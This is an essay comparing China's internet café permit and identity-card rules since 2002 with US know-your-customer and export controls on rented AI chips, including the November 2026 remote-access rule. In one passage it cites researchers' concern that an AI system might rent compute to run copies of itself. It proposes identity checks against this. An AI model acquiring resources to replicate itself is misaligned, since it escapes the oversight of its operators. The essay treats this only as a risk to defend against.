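# China's internet café licensing and identity rules as a precedent for know-your-customer checks on rented AI compute

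## Internet cafés, rented AI chips and the problem of the unknown user

An internet café sells the public time on its own internet-connected computers. In China, internet cafés, or *wangba* ("net bars"), were among the main ways to get online in the 2000s. From 2002, national rules required every café to hold a permit, check each customer's identity document, keep log-on records and give the authorities access to them.

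Governments now have a similar worry about AI chips rented over the internet. Firms that build or run large AI models often rent chips this way, and the company renting them out may know little about who is using them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 instead addresses the supply of chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies. The café rules are an older, very large-scale case of a state making the owners of shared computers answerable for the people who use them.

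### The café around 2000

Few Chinese families owned a computer. Gallup found that 2 percent of households had one in 1997, 4 percent in 1999 and 13 percent in its next survey, according to Burkholder's *Internet Use*. CERNET's *Internet Users Up to 22.50Mn in China* (2001) reports 22.5 million internet users and 8.9 million online computers around the end of 2000, so people were clearly sharing machines.

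Outside the big cities, Chinese internet users mostly shared computers in cafés. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Approaching the Internet in Small Chinese Cities* (2003), a study of five small cities, puts average disposable income in one of them, Guangshui in Hubei province, at about US$500 a year. Hardly anyone there could afford a home computer, but an hour in a café cost roughly 12 to 25 US cents, compared with about three yuan (40 cents) in Beijing, and 83 percent of the city's internet users went to one. Nationally, the share of users who went to cafés was smaller. ClickZ's *China's Online Population* reports that in the official survey of January 2001, slightly more than 60 percent of users went online at home and just under 44 percent at an office. MIT Technology Review's *The Chinese Columbine* (2002) cites a 2000 Cheskin study that found about a third of users relied mainly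 on cafés to get online.

Money was only part of the reason people went to internet cafés. For *A Hybrid Cultural Ecology*, Lindtner, Nardi and colleagues spent six weeks in 2007 with Chinese players of the online game World of Warcraft and interviewed 80 people. Student dormitory rooms slept four to eight, and many young professionals lived with their parents, who often disapproved of gaming. Cafés had faster machines and air conditioning, and friends could sit together. One young professional who owned good equipment still went out to play, saying that "Home has no atmosphere." Gamers were more likely than most to feel that way, but the small-city study also found that young people went online mainly for entertainment.

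Opening a café took little capital. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences calculated that a family could set up a five-computer café for about $1,875, take in about $12 a day at 20 cents an hour, and recover the investment within half a year. In Yima, a city in Henan province, the number of cafés grew from one or two to 50 or 60 in about six months.

The permit system did not keep up with this growth. Time's *China, Unplugged* (2002) gives about 46,000 licensed cafés nationwide and an estimated 150,000 unlicensed ones. The second figure is only a rough guess, because the unlicensed cafés were hiding, but the two together are consistent with the total of 200,000 in *Fire Shows Price of Internet Crackdown* (Bezlova, 2002). Bezlova also writes that the authorities disliked the cafés because, for a few yuan, young people could browse anonymously and look for ways around the blocks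 on foreign websites.

### The Lanjisu fire and the rules of 2002

At about 2:40 in the morning on 16 June 2002, a fire broke out at Lanjisu ("Blue Speed"), a two-storey internet café in Haidian, Beijing's university district. Two boys aged 13 and 14, who had argued with the staff two weeks earlier, confessed to starting the fire with petrol, according to VOA's *Chinese Police Arrest Suspects in Internet Cafe Fire* (2002). The door was bolted and the windows had iron bars. Twenty-five people died, many of them students. Early reports give 24 deaths because one of the injured survived until 20 June, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Crackdown on Internet cafes in China follows Beijing fire* (2002).

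Lanjisu, like most internet cafés in Beijing, had no permit. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the state news agency Xinhua had counted only 200 legal cafés among the city's 2,400. The locked door and the missing permit were probably connected. Bezlova writes that witnesses suggested the manager had locked the door to avoid random police checks, and VOA describes bolted doors and barred windows as common in unlicensed cafés trying to avoid the police. A computer science student told VOA that if the authorities sincerely wanted to protect people, they would make licences easier to get. The student had a point, because pressure on unlicensed cafés had pushed part of the trade into rooms that were harder to inspect and harder to leave.

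Beijing's mayor, Liu Qi, closed every café in the city within hours, and by July a national campaign against unlicensed cafés had begun. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued national regulations on 29 September that took effect on 15 November. China Law & Practice's *Administration of Places of Business for the Provision of Internet Access Services* (2002) describes them as covering licensing, surveillance and customer records. According to InternetNews' *China Shutters 3,300 Cybercafes*, they also banned minors and required cafés to close by midnight.

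Licensed cafés already had to log their customers before the Lanjisu fire. Four government bodies, including the police ministry, had issued national measures on cafés in April 2001. In the notice announcing those measures, the State Council (2001) credited cafés with spreading knowledge of the internet among the young, but complained of "eroticism, gambling, violence, superstition" and a threat to social stability. Customer logs also do not protect anyone from fire. The fire therefore seems to have given the government an occasion to tighten controls that it wanted mostly for other reasons. Judging the café rules as a precedent requires knowing which of their several purposes a given measure served.

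*Cybercafés in China* (Qiu, 2013) divides the history of the trade into four phases: "technological enlightenment" in the late 1990s, years of crackdown after 1999, renewed growth from 2004 to 2008, and consolidation from 2009. The fire happened during the crackdown. Official survey data from June 2007 showed that cafés had overtaken the workplace as the second most common place to go online, after home. Pew Research Center's *Internet Cafes in Rural China* (2007) reports this finding and a freeze on new cafés earlier that year. It adds that unofficial cafés were reportedly appearing in private houses, where the authorities had trouble monitoring them.

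### What each party to a chip rental can see

Most companies that develop AI rent computing power ("compute") instead of owning the data centres they use. Egan and Heim (2023) explain in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that large models need so much compute that building and maintaining the hardware is impractical for most developers. Developers usually rent through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer runs its own software on remote servers, storage and networking. Compute providers, the companies that rent out this processing power, include giants such as Amazon and Microsoft, smaller clouds that specialise in AI, and resellers that buy capacity from other providers.

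Suppose a property company in Malaysia buys two thousand AI chips for a data hall and leases the hall to a cloud company. The cloud company sells a block of that capacity to a reseller in Singapore, which rents it to a software firm that runs an app with fifty thousand users. The property company knows its tenant. The cloud company knows the reseller's name and bank details. It also knows how many chips the order covers, how they are connected, and how many hours they run, because it bills by the chip-hour. It does not know what the software firm is computing and may never have heard of the firm. The reseller knows the firm's name but perhaps nothing about who owns it. Only the firm has any contact with the app's users.

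Providers have partly chosen not to see what their customers do, because customers want it that way. Some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to look at a customer's data. Egan and Heim concede that a provider can ask customers what they intend to do but may have trouble verifying the answer, since training a large model and running a finished one both use a great deal of compute. They think the type of cluster and the number of chip-hours would often give a clue, and they propose that providers look into "sublessors", the customers of a customer, where relevant.

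A café had none of these layers. The person who took the money could see the person at the keyboard.

### Why governments want to know, and what knowing means

The newest rules stem from export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but for years those restrictions did not clearly cover Chinese companies that rented the same chips abroad. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, US cloud companies did not have to verify their customers' identities before giving them access to advanced chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a discussion of the January 2025 export rules, the analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. Oracle already knew who ByteDance was, and in a case like that the open question is whether the customer may have the chips.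 Identity checks matter more for customers the cloud company does not recognize.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls. BIS (2026) said its November 2026 rule aimed to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions by computing remotely in third countries. (BIS calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to or for certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP),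 the US measure of chip power, calculated roughly as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, or 16,000 TPP, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

The second reason is safety, and it applies to domestic customers as much as foreign ones. Egan and Heim worry about future models that could carry out automated cyberattacks or help non-experts design biological weapons. Training such a model would take a great deal of compute, so they think the provider is well placed to notice an attempt. They also consider the possibility that an AI system might try to rent compute for itself, perhaps to run more copies of itself, and suggest that checks should confirm there is a legitimate legal entity behind every account. They acknowledge that a scheme aimed at large customers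 would miss some specialised models that raise biological or chemical weapons concerns but need little compute.

Their remedy is know-your-customer (KYC), a duty on businesses to identify their customers and assess the risk they pose. The idea comes from banking. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act, later amended by the USA PATRIOT Act, requires financial institutions to identify customers and their "beneficial owners" (the individuals who ultimately own or control a customer), examine riskier customers more closely, keep monitoring customers and report suspicious activity. The Financial Action Task Force, which the Group of Seven set up in 1989, promotes similar standards internationally. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and that banks largely ignored them until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank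 of Boston. Café managers had to record customers' identities, but KYC also requires banks to assess the risk each customer poses.

### Where the two cases differ

Chinese internet café rules and KYC for compute both make the business that provides access to shared equipment responsible for knowing who its users are. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two. Egan and Heim draw their lessons from banks, but banks don't give customers a powerful machine to use. Cafés are a closer parallel to compute providers in that respect, though a weaker one in several others.

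An internet café's customer was physically there, so a clerk, or a police officer who walked in, could compare the customer's face with a photograph. A compute customer may be on another continent from both the chips and the company that owns them, so every check relies on documents, payments and network traffic.

Rented compute seems easier to supervise than internet cafés because it has fewer providers. China had tens of thousands of licensed cafés to supervise and perhaps three times as many unlicensed ones. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect a small number of customers at a small number of American providers, because few companies own enough advanced chips to matter. A company can't set up 750 H100s in a front room for $1,875, as someone could with a café. But a reseller only needs an account with a chip owner, so that part of the market could come to look more like Yima, with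 its 50 or 60 cafés.

The cafés were also all in one country, under a government that could shut them overnight, whereas data centres are spread across many countries. The November 2026 rule applies abroad by controlling the chips themselves. According to Morrison Foerster, it also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there might be sent on elsewhere. The US government can refuse to supply more chips to a data centre in Malaysia, but it cannot send in an inspector the way the Beijing police could at a café.

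A café customer was a person with an identity card, but a compute customer is usually a company. Even if that company is genuine, with a registered office and real directors, the owner that matters may be two or three levels up. US chip export rules already take the parent company into account. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports guidance from May 2026 that a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence wherever it is. A BIS rule of 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) also requires applicants for certain chip licences to list the remote end users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. In the Malaysian example, that would mean finding out who owns the software firm, which has never signed a contract with either the property company or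 the cloud company.

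## Deciding which venues need a licence

A government that makes businesses check their customers must decide which businesses to cover. In 2002 China covered every business that let the public go online on its computers. In 2026 the United States more narrowly targeted the supply of chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from certain countries.

### The café permit of 2002

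The State Council's *Regulation for Administration of Internet Access Service Places* (2002), usually known as Decree 363, sets China's national rules for internet cafés. It applies to any place of business, "such as internet bar or cyber-cafe", that gives the public internet access through computers. It does not cover computer rooms that schools and libraries run for their own users. The definition has no minimum size, so a shop with three computers needed a permit just as a hall with three hundred did.

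A permit had many conditions, most of them vague. The applicant had to be an enterprise with a name, an address and articles of association, and its capital and premises had to be "suitable" for the business. It needed a fixed network address, a network security system and qualified staff. The premises had to meet fire-safety rules and could not be in a residential building or within 200 metres of a primary or middle school. The culture ministry also set minimum sizes. A family with five computers and $1,875 would have struggled to meet most of these conditions. The ministry, with the provincial culture departments, could also limit the number of cafés, so an applicant who met every other condition might still not get a permit.

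Applicants dealt with three agencies in turn.

| Step | Who decided | What they looked at | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval to prepare | Culture department, county level or above | Articles of association, identity of the person in charge, proof of funds, title or planned lease | 20 working days |
| Security approval | Police at the same level | Network security and fire safety, with a visit | 20 working days |
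| Permit | Culture department | The full list of conditions, with a visit | 15 working days |
| Business licence | Industry and commerce department | Registration of the business | None given |

The first three steps add up to at most 55 working days, or eleven weeks, plus the time the applicant took to fit out the premises after the first approval. The culture department and the police had to give written reasons for a refusal. Once a café was open, the culture department supervised its business and the police looked after network security, public order and fire safety. The industry and commerce department was mainly responsible for dealing with unlicensed cafés. Neither these departments nor their staff could take part in running a café.

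Under measures that the Ministry of Information Industry (2001) and three other bodies issued in April 2001, a café first needed approval from the police and culture departments, and the provincial telecoms authority then had up to 60 days to issue the permit. A year later, the State Council's Decree 363 made the culture departments responsible for issuing permits. This suggests the government had come to see cafés more as places of entertainment than as telecoms businesses.

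The 2001 measures also forbade internet service providers to connect a café that had no permit. Decree 363 has no such clause and only requires the café to connect through a licensed provider. This looks weaker, because a café can hide from an inspector more easily than from the company that supplies its line.

Article 12 of the decree forbids a café to alter, lend, rent out or transfer its permit. Limits on the number of cafés made permits scarce, so without this rule a holder could have rented out the permit, and the authorities would have vetted one person while another ran the business. Permit holders also needed new approval to move or rebuild a café or change its number of computers. In principle, the authorities therefore knew who ran each licensed café, where it was and how many computers it had.

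This procedure seems to have lasted for more than a decade. *Regulations on Administration of Business Premises for Internet Access Services* (2015), an English version that China Daily posted in September of that year, lists the same steps, order and time limits. Under amendments made from 2016 onwards, a café owner now registers the enterprise before applying to the culture department for the permit.

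### Hotels that rented out gaming computers

E-sports hotels put high-end gaming computers in their guest rooms, and many guests came mainly to play. These hotels look like internet cafés under the wording of Decree 363, because members of the public paid to go online on the owner's computers. But they were also licensed as hotels and already had to register their guests.

Treating hotels with gaming rooms as internet cafés would have had odd results. Under the 2002 rules, a café could open only between 8 a.m. and midnight, which makes no sense for a bedroom. Cafés also had to keep out minors, so a family with a child could not have stayed in a hotel that had a few gaming rooms on one floor.

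In a separate notice in August 2023, the Ministry of Culture and Tourism and the Ministry of Public Security treated these hotels as a kind of lodging but applied the café rule they cared about most, the ban on minors. A hotel made up entirely of gaming rooms may not admit minors, and a hotel with both gaming and ordinary rooms must keep them out of the gaming area.

Computing has similar borderline cases. A company that lets customers send questions to a finished AI model runs chips on their behalf but doesn't rent them any. The US rule of November 2026 covers access to computing power "to or for" a listed company, and lawyers could argue about whether that includes answering that company's questions. Following the approach in the hotel notice, regulators could leave such a business in its own category and apply only the duty that matters, the customer check.

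### Why renting a chip was not an export

For most of the cloud industry's history, US export controls did not cover rented computing. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. An export meant shipping hardware, sending software or code out of the country, or making software available for download abroad. BIS did not count letting foreigners use software on an American server if they could not download it.

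Controlling where a product goes makes sense if the danger lies in a foreign company having it, taking it apart or passing it on. It makes much less sense for AI chips, because a company that wants to train a model needs computing power and has little reason to care where the chip is. This gap let Chinese companies rent abroad the chips they could not buy.

BIS closed part of this gap before 2026. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) dates the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to November 2023. The requirement covered a Chinese company buying chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but not one renting chips from a Malaysian owner. Some large projects also came with conditions about customers. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the US government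 was already applying know-your-customer requirements case by case or through agreements with individual countries.

*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed International, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) adds that some of the chips in its deals with Nvidia may have ended up in China itself. The government therefore had to deal with both remote access and smuggling, and a control on one would not stop the other. The November rule has a separate licence requirement for each.

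### The licence in the 2026 rule

BIS administers the rule, although its announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains the text, which covers renting in a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. Under that section, anyone who exports chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are for a data centre that will give a listed company access to more than 12 million TPP. A "listed company" here is one with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule does not make renting itself an export, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes it that way.

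In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely. Officials can infer it when a company ignores facts it already has or deliberately avoids learning others. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns or controls them.

Suppose the two thousand chips in the Malaysian data hall are H100s, and the software firm at the end of the chain has a parent company in Shenzhen. If the firm rents 900 chips, it has access to about 14.2 million TPP, which is over the threshold. Renting through a reseller makes no difference, because indirect access counts. If the chip seller knew about the plan before shipping, it needed a licence.

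If the software firm only arrived a year later, the original sale was lawful, but the new arrangement needs a licence. BIS counts the change of use as a transfer, and whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, has to get the licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement, because the exemption that US export rules often give foreign products with only a small share of American parts does not apply here.

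If the firm rents 400 chips instead, it has about 6.3 million TPP, and § 744.24 does not apply, assuming the data centre has no other listed customers.

Data centres that were already supplying listed companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to get a licence. Any still unlicensed after that "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future chips because BIS has little direct power over a Malaysian company that owns its chips outright. It is still a sharp change of tone from guidance published on 31 May, in which BIS (2026) said that bona fide data-centre operators did not have to stop using advanced chips they already had, even if those chips had arrived without a required licence.

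BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it thinks they do not pose the same security threat. The exemption matters a great deal to a company like ByteDance, whose main product is a feed of recommended videos. It also makes the rule harder to apply, because a chip used to rank videos could also train a language model, and the provider often can't see which it is doing. Decree 363's exemption for school and library computer rooms was easier to apply because an inspector could identify those rooms by visiting them.

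### How many chips is 12 million?

At 15,832 TPP each, 757 H100s fit under the threshold, and the 758th takes a data centre over it.

The number of chips that fit under the November threshold falls quickly for newer models. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a January BIS policy under which some chips below 21,000 TPP can get case-by-case review for export to China. About 571 chips at that ceiling would fit under the threshold, compared with 333 of Nvidia's B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each. For Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, the number depends on which of the advertised speeds counts.

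| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips that fit under 12 million TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 757 |
| Chip at the January 2026 ceiling | 21,000 | 571 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 to 200,000 | 60 to 85 |

Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, so the US rule's threshold in late 2026 is roughly one rack. Decree 363 counts machines, so a café owner who bought faster computers kept the same permit. Under the US rule, a data centre can cross the threshold by upgrading its chips, without adding customers or machines.

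BIS uses a threshold to reach computing "at a computing power level" that could train or run advanced models. The H100 figure fits that aim fairly well. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. With 757 of them, the job would take about five months, so a company just under the threshold could still train a serious model by 2024 standards. Today's leading models take far more computing. Because TPP measures speed, the rule limits how much computing a data centre can supply at once, but not how long a customer can use it.

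Industry has yet to make most of its formal case against the threshold. Commerce issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments, as Johnson reports, and is accepting them until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster has told clients that the threshold and the method of adding up computing power are "key issues" to raise. The obvious complaint seems to be that it takes fewer and fewer chips to reach the threshold. A rack or so of Rubins is a large purchase, but an ordinary business might rent that much to run its customer service, and BIS would have to judge each such case. There is also a reasonable case against raising the threshold. If fewer of the newer chips can do the same work, a threshold fixed in TPP is working as intended, and raising it every year would let listed companies rent steadily more powerful clusters. I expect a dispute over whether the threshold should rise as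 chips improve, which never arose with the café permit because its purposes did not depend on how fast the computers were.

### Adding up data centres

A limit per building would be easy to avoid, so BIS also counts computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator has one site in Johor and another in Bangkok, and each supplies 500 H100s (7.9 million TPP) to Chinese companies. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the operator needs a licence.

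Cloud companies routinely connect their sites, so operators with several sites have reason to worry about the definition. Morrison Foerster suggests they consider separating the computing that serves listed customers from the rest. Separation would partly achieve what BIS wants, because training one large model usually needs chips with fast connections between them. It would do much less to restrict running finished models, because a company can spread that work across unconnected sites.

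The count is also per data centre, not per customer. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated data centres, for a total of 2,100, without any of the three exceeding the threshold. Their operators might not know about the other rentals. Chinese café regulators did not have this problem, because a person can sit at only one computer at a time.

Another objection is that data centres that rented chips to Chinese companies before November could cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of those rentals "significant but contestable". A company deciding whether to apply for a licence by February has to consider what it might admit in the application about the previous two years.

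### The five added countries

The rule now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.

*Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) objects that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for the choice. There is some evidence, at least for Southeast Asia. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found that China reports importing Taiwanese-made servers worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports shipping to China. Taiwan records where it sends the goods and China records where they were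 made, so a gap that large suggests that many servers reach China through other countries.

Those figures include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China. The authors think many of the machines contain AI chips because those passing through Indonesia and Malaysia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average. That is a good reason for suspicion, but an average price can't show what is in a particular crate, and this evidence doesn't cover Brazil.

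The rule's first effects went beyond what it banned. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia had told the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which the rule does not prohibit. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order, and banks paused loans for related projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis put the total for delayed or cancelled AI cloud business at $12.58 billion. Suppliers uncertain about licences seem to have decided to wait. A few days before the rule came out, Patel and colleagues (2026) supported some restrictions on China in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, but warned that poorly designed ones would damage American interests.

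### A permit for every venue or a licence for some supply

A café permit depended on the owner, the room and the equipment, and applicants did not have to say anything about future customers. Cafés had to check customers' identity cards later, as a condition of staying in business. Under § 744.24, whether anyone needs a licence depends on the customers. The section does not apply to a data centre with a hundred thousand chips and no listed customers, but it may apply to a much smaller one with a single Chinese tenant.

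The US approach spares most of the industry from applying for a licence, but it also gives BIS less information. Permits gave the Chinese authorities a list of legal cafés, and each café had to display its permit, so an inspector could quickly tell whether it was legal. A displayed permit could not show whether a data centre supplies 757 H100s to listed companies or 758. BIS learns about the arrangement if someone applies for a licence, and the most likely applicants are those who have looked carefully at their customers.

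Requiring every venue to have a permit works only if most venues get one. China already required permits before the Lanjisu fire, yet Time estimated that there were three unlicensed cafés for every licensed one. Data centres with hundreds of advanced chips are far fewer and much harder to hide, because they need a lot of electricity and a supplier willing to sell them the chips. A full register therefore looks more practical for large compute providers than it was for cafés. It would be less practical for resellers, who may own no hardware.

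The United States has tried approaches closer to the café model. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes a scheme from October 2024 for approving individual data centres in advance. The departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State all had to agree, and the operator could face on-site reviews, security requirements and reporting duties. BIS would then list the approved data centre in the export regulations by name and location. The approval was effectively a permit, involving four departments compared with three for a café, but it made chips easier to get and was not required to do business.

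In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Objections from industry and allied governments defeated the rule before anyone could see how it worked. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and a November 2026 rule formally rescinds it. A register that only recorded who had large numbers of chips, without requiring permission to use them, would burden companies less and give BIS records to check licence applications against.

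Data centres inside the United States would need to be on such a register too, just as a café in Beijing needed the same permit as one in Yima. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Selling chips to a data centre in Texas is not an export, so a licensing rule for exports and foreign transfers does not cover it.

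## Establishing who the customer is

Applying the November 2026 rule requires finding out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. Internet café clerks had a much easier job, because they only had to compare an identity card with a face, but some still let in people they should have turned away.

### The check at the counter

Article 23 of Decree 363, in the English version that China Daily posted, required a café to "check and register the identity cards or other valid credentials" of its customers. The café also had to record their log-on information and keep all of this information for at least 60 days. It did not specify how clerks should compare a card with its holder, and they did not have to ask what customers planned to do online.

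Chinese internet cafés could not admit anyone under 18. A Chinese identity card gives the holder's date of birth, so a clerk who compared the card with the customer could tell both who the customer was and whether they were old enough to enter.

Cafés at first wrote customers' names in a book. Euroradio's *Harder to enter Internet café in Belarus rather than in China* remarks that Chinese customers could give a false name and expect trouble only if the police raided the café and checked the book against customers' identity cards. The article is about Belarus and mentions this only in passing, but it would help explain why officials wanted a better system. In 2002, after the Lanjisu fire, The Register reported that Jiangxi province had already issued more than 200,000 cards under a new system for identifying criminals online.

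In 2005, Beijing introduced a machine that photographed each first-time internet café customer, scanned their identity card and sent the photo and scan to the city's cultural law enforcement agency. *Beijing Requires Photo Registration at All Internet Cafes by December* (2008), from the CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China, reports that 1,500 of the city's cafés were using the machine by October 2008 and that the rest had until mid-December to install it. A spokesperson for the agency said the aim was to stop several people from using the same card, which was one way teenagers got in.

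Guangzhou required only card readers. According to Marbridge Consulting's *Guangzhou Mandates ID Card Swipe at Internet Cafes* (2010), the city gave its roughly 1,000 registered cafés until the end of June 2010 to install a log-in system that read the newer national identity card. Owners could choose from about ten approved readers, and installation cost around 4,000 yuan (about $590) per café, or four million yuan citywide. Radio Free Asia's *'Illegal' Internet Cafes Closed* reports that by early 2011 many Chinese cafés required customers to swipe a card before going online.

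Even a small café could afford a card reader. In 2012, 59 percent of cafés had a yearly net income of up to 100,000 yuan, according to the trade association's *China Internet Cafe Market Annual Report 2012* (全国网吧行业协会, 2013). For a café at the top of that range, a reader was a one-time expense of about two weeks' income. The check may also have reduced cafés' business. Radio Free Asia cites a culture ministry report that café turnover fell by nearly 13 percent after the new rules, but the number of café users rose by 21 percent in the same year, so it is hard to argue that card readers drove people away.

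The check was easy for cafés mainly because the state had already established each citizen's identity and issued a standard card that a standard machine could read. Customers brought the card to the counter. No government issues companies a card that names their ultimate parent, so a compute provider has to work out who that is from registers and whatever the customer chooses to disclose.

### Cards that belonged to someone else

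A café manager named Guo in Jinan, the capital of Shandong province, kept an identity card with Barack Obama's name and photograph and the address of the White House. SecurityWeek's *‘Obama’ Surfs Internet from Chinese Cafe* reports that Guo had stuck a printout onto a genuine card, which its owner had lost in 2010, and used it to let in customers without papers. Minors and customers who wanted to stay anonymous used the card heavily, according to Worldcrunch. Police found it during a routine inspection.

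A paper photograph doesn't alter the chip inside a card. If Guo's café had an electronic reader, its log would presumably have shown the card's real owner, a man named Wang, spending long hours at a café he might never have visited again. That false record would have been worse for an investigator than no record.

vmenkov (2011), a foreign traveller blogging about cafés mostly in Jiangsu province, reports something similar. Staff usually swiped a Chinese national identity card, but various places accepted a passport, a foreign identity card and, once, a library card. In some cases staff seemed to have swiped somebody else's national card on the blogger's behalf. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible, because Article 23 allowed "other valid credentials" and a machine built for one kind of card could not record them.

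In both accounts the staff supplied the card, so a card that was harder to forge would not have helped. Guo and the Jiangsu clerks wanted the customer's money, or perhaps just wanted to get the customer seated. The trade association, 全国网吧行业协会, found that half of café workers in 2012 were between 18 and 23, and that about three-quarters left within a year of starting. The people checking cards were therefore often new to the job and only a few years older than the minors they had to turn away.

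National figures on borrowed cards do not seem to exist. The closest figures, in the same yearbook, cover all violations. Inspectors made about 2.4 million visits to cafés in 2012 and opened about 34,200 cases, or one for every 70 visits. Their main target that year was cafés that admitted minors. The low rate could mean that most cafés obeyed the rules, or that borrowed cards are easy to hide when an inspector walks in.

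Minors were still getting into cafés more than a decade after the ban. Wu (2016), in *Face recognition technology to block children from internet cafes*, describes two teenagers, aged 17 and 16, who died after collapsing in cafés in 2014 and 2015. In response, Jiangxi province began installing face recognition in more than 5,000 cafés so that clerks would no longer decide who was old enough. The system would report children to the authorities as soon as they logged on. Wu's article was published during the installation, so it provides no evidence of whether the system worked.

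Compute providers have the same conflict of interest as the café clerk, but with far more money involved. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a customer who rents 900 H100s for a year pays about $15.8 million. The salesperson who would lose that contract should probably not decide whether the customer's documents are valid.

They also lack the clerk's main advantage, which was having the customer in the room. Chinese online game companies have to check players' real names remotely, and KrASIA's *Fake IDs and smartphone arcades* describes a small industry that sells adults' credentials to minors. A company can confirm that a name and number belong to a real adult, but it has much more trouble confirming that the adult is the one playing.

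### What the 2024 proposal would have required

A Chinese company that rents chips in Texas falls outside the November 2026 rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have required it to identify itself. The proposal covered any American company or person offering IaaS, with no minimum size. A free trial account on one virtual server counted, just as a café with three computers did under Decree 363.

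Each provider would have to write and follow a Customer Identification Program (CIP) suited to its size, its products and the risks it faced. The provider would first have to determine whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the country. It would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to check this, and could not rely on the customer's word alone. If they were all U.S. persons, the rest of the programme would not apply to them.

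Before opening an account, everyone else would have to give the provider their name, address, email address, telephone number, the places from which they would use the service, and their means and source of payment, including the credit card number or cryptocurrency wallet. A company would also give its principal place of business, the jurisdiction under whose law it was organised, and the names of its beneficial owners. The provider would also record the IP addresses from which the customer connected, though this is more a part of record-keeping than of the opening check.

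Then the provider had to verify the information. It could use documents, other methods such as checking outside databases, or both, as long as it could form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". If it couldn't, its CIP had to set out when to refuse the account, when to allow restricted use during the checks, and when to close the account.

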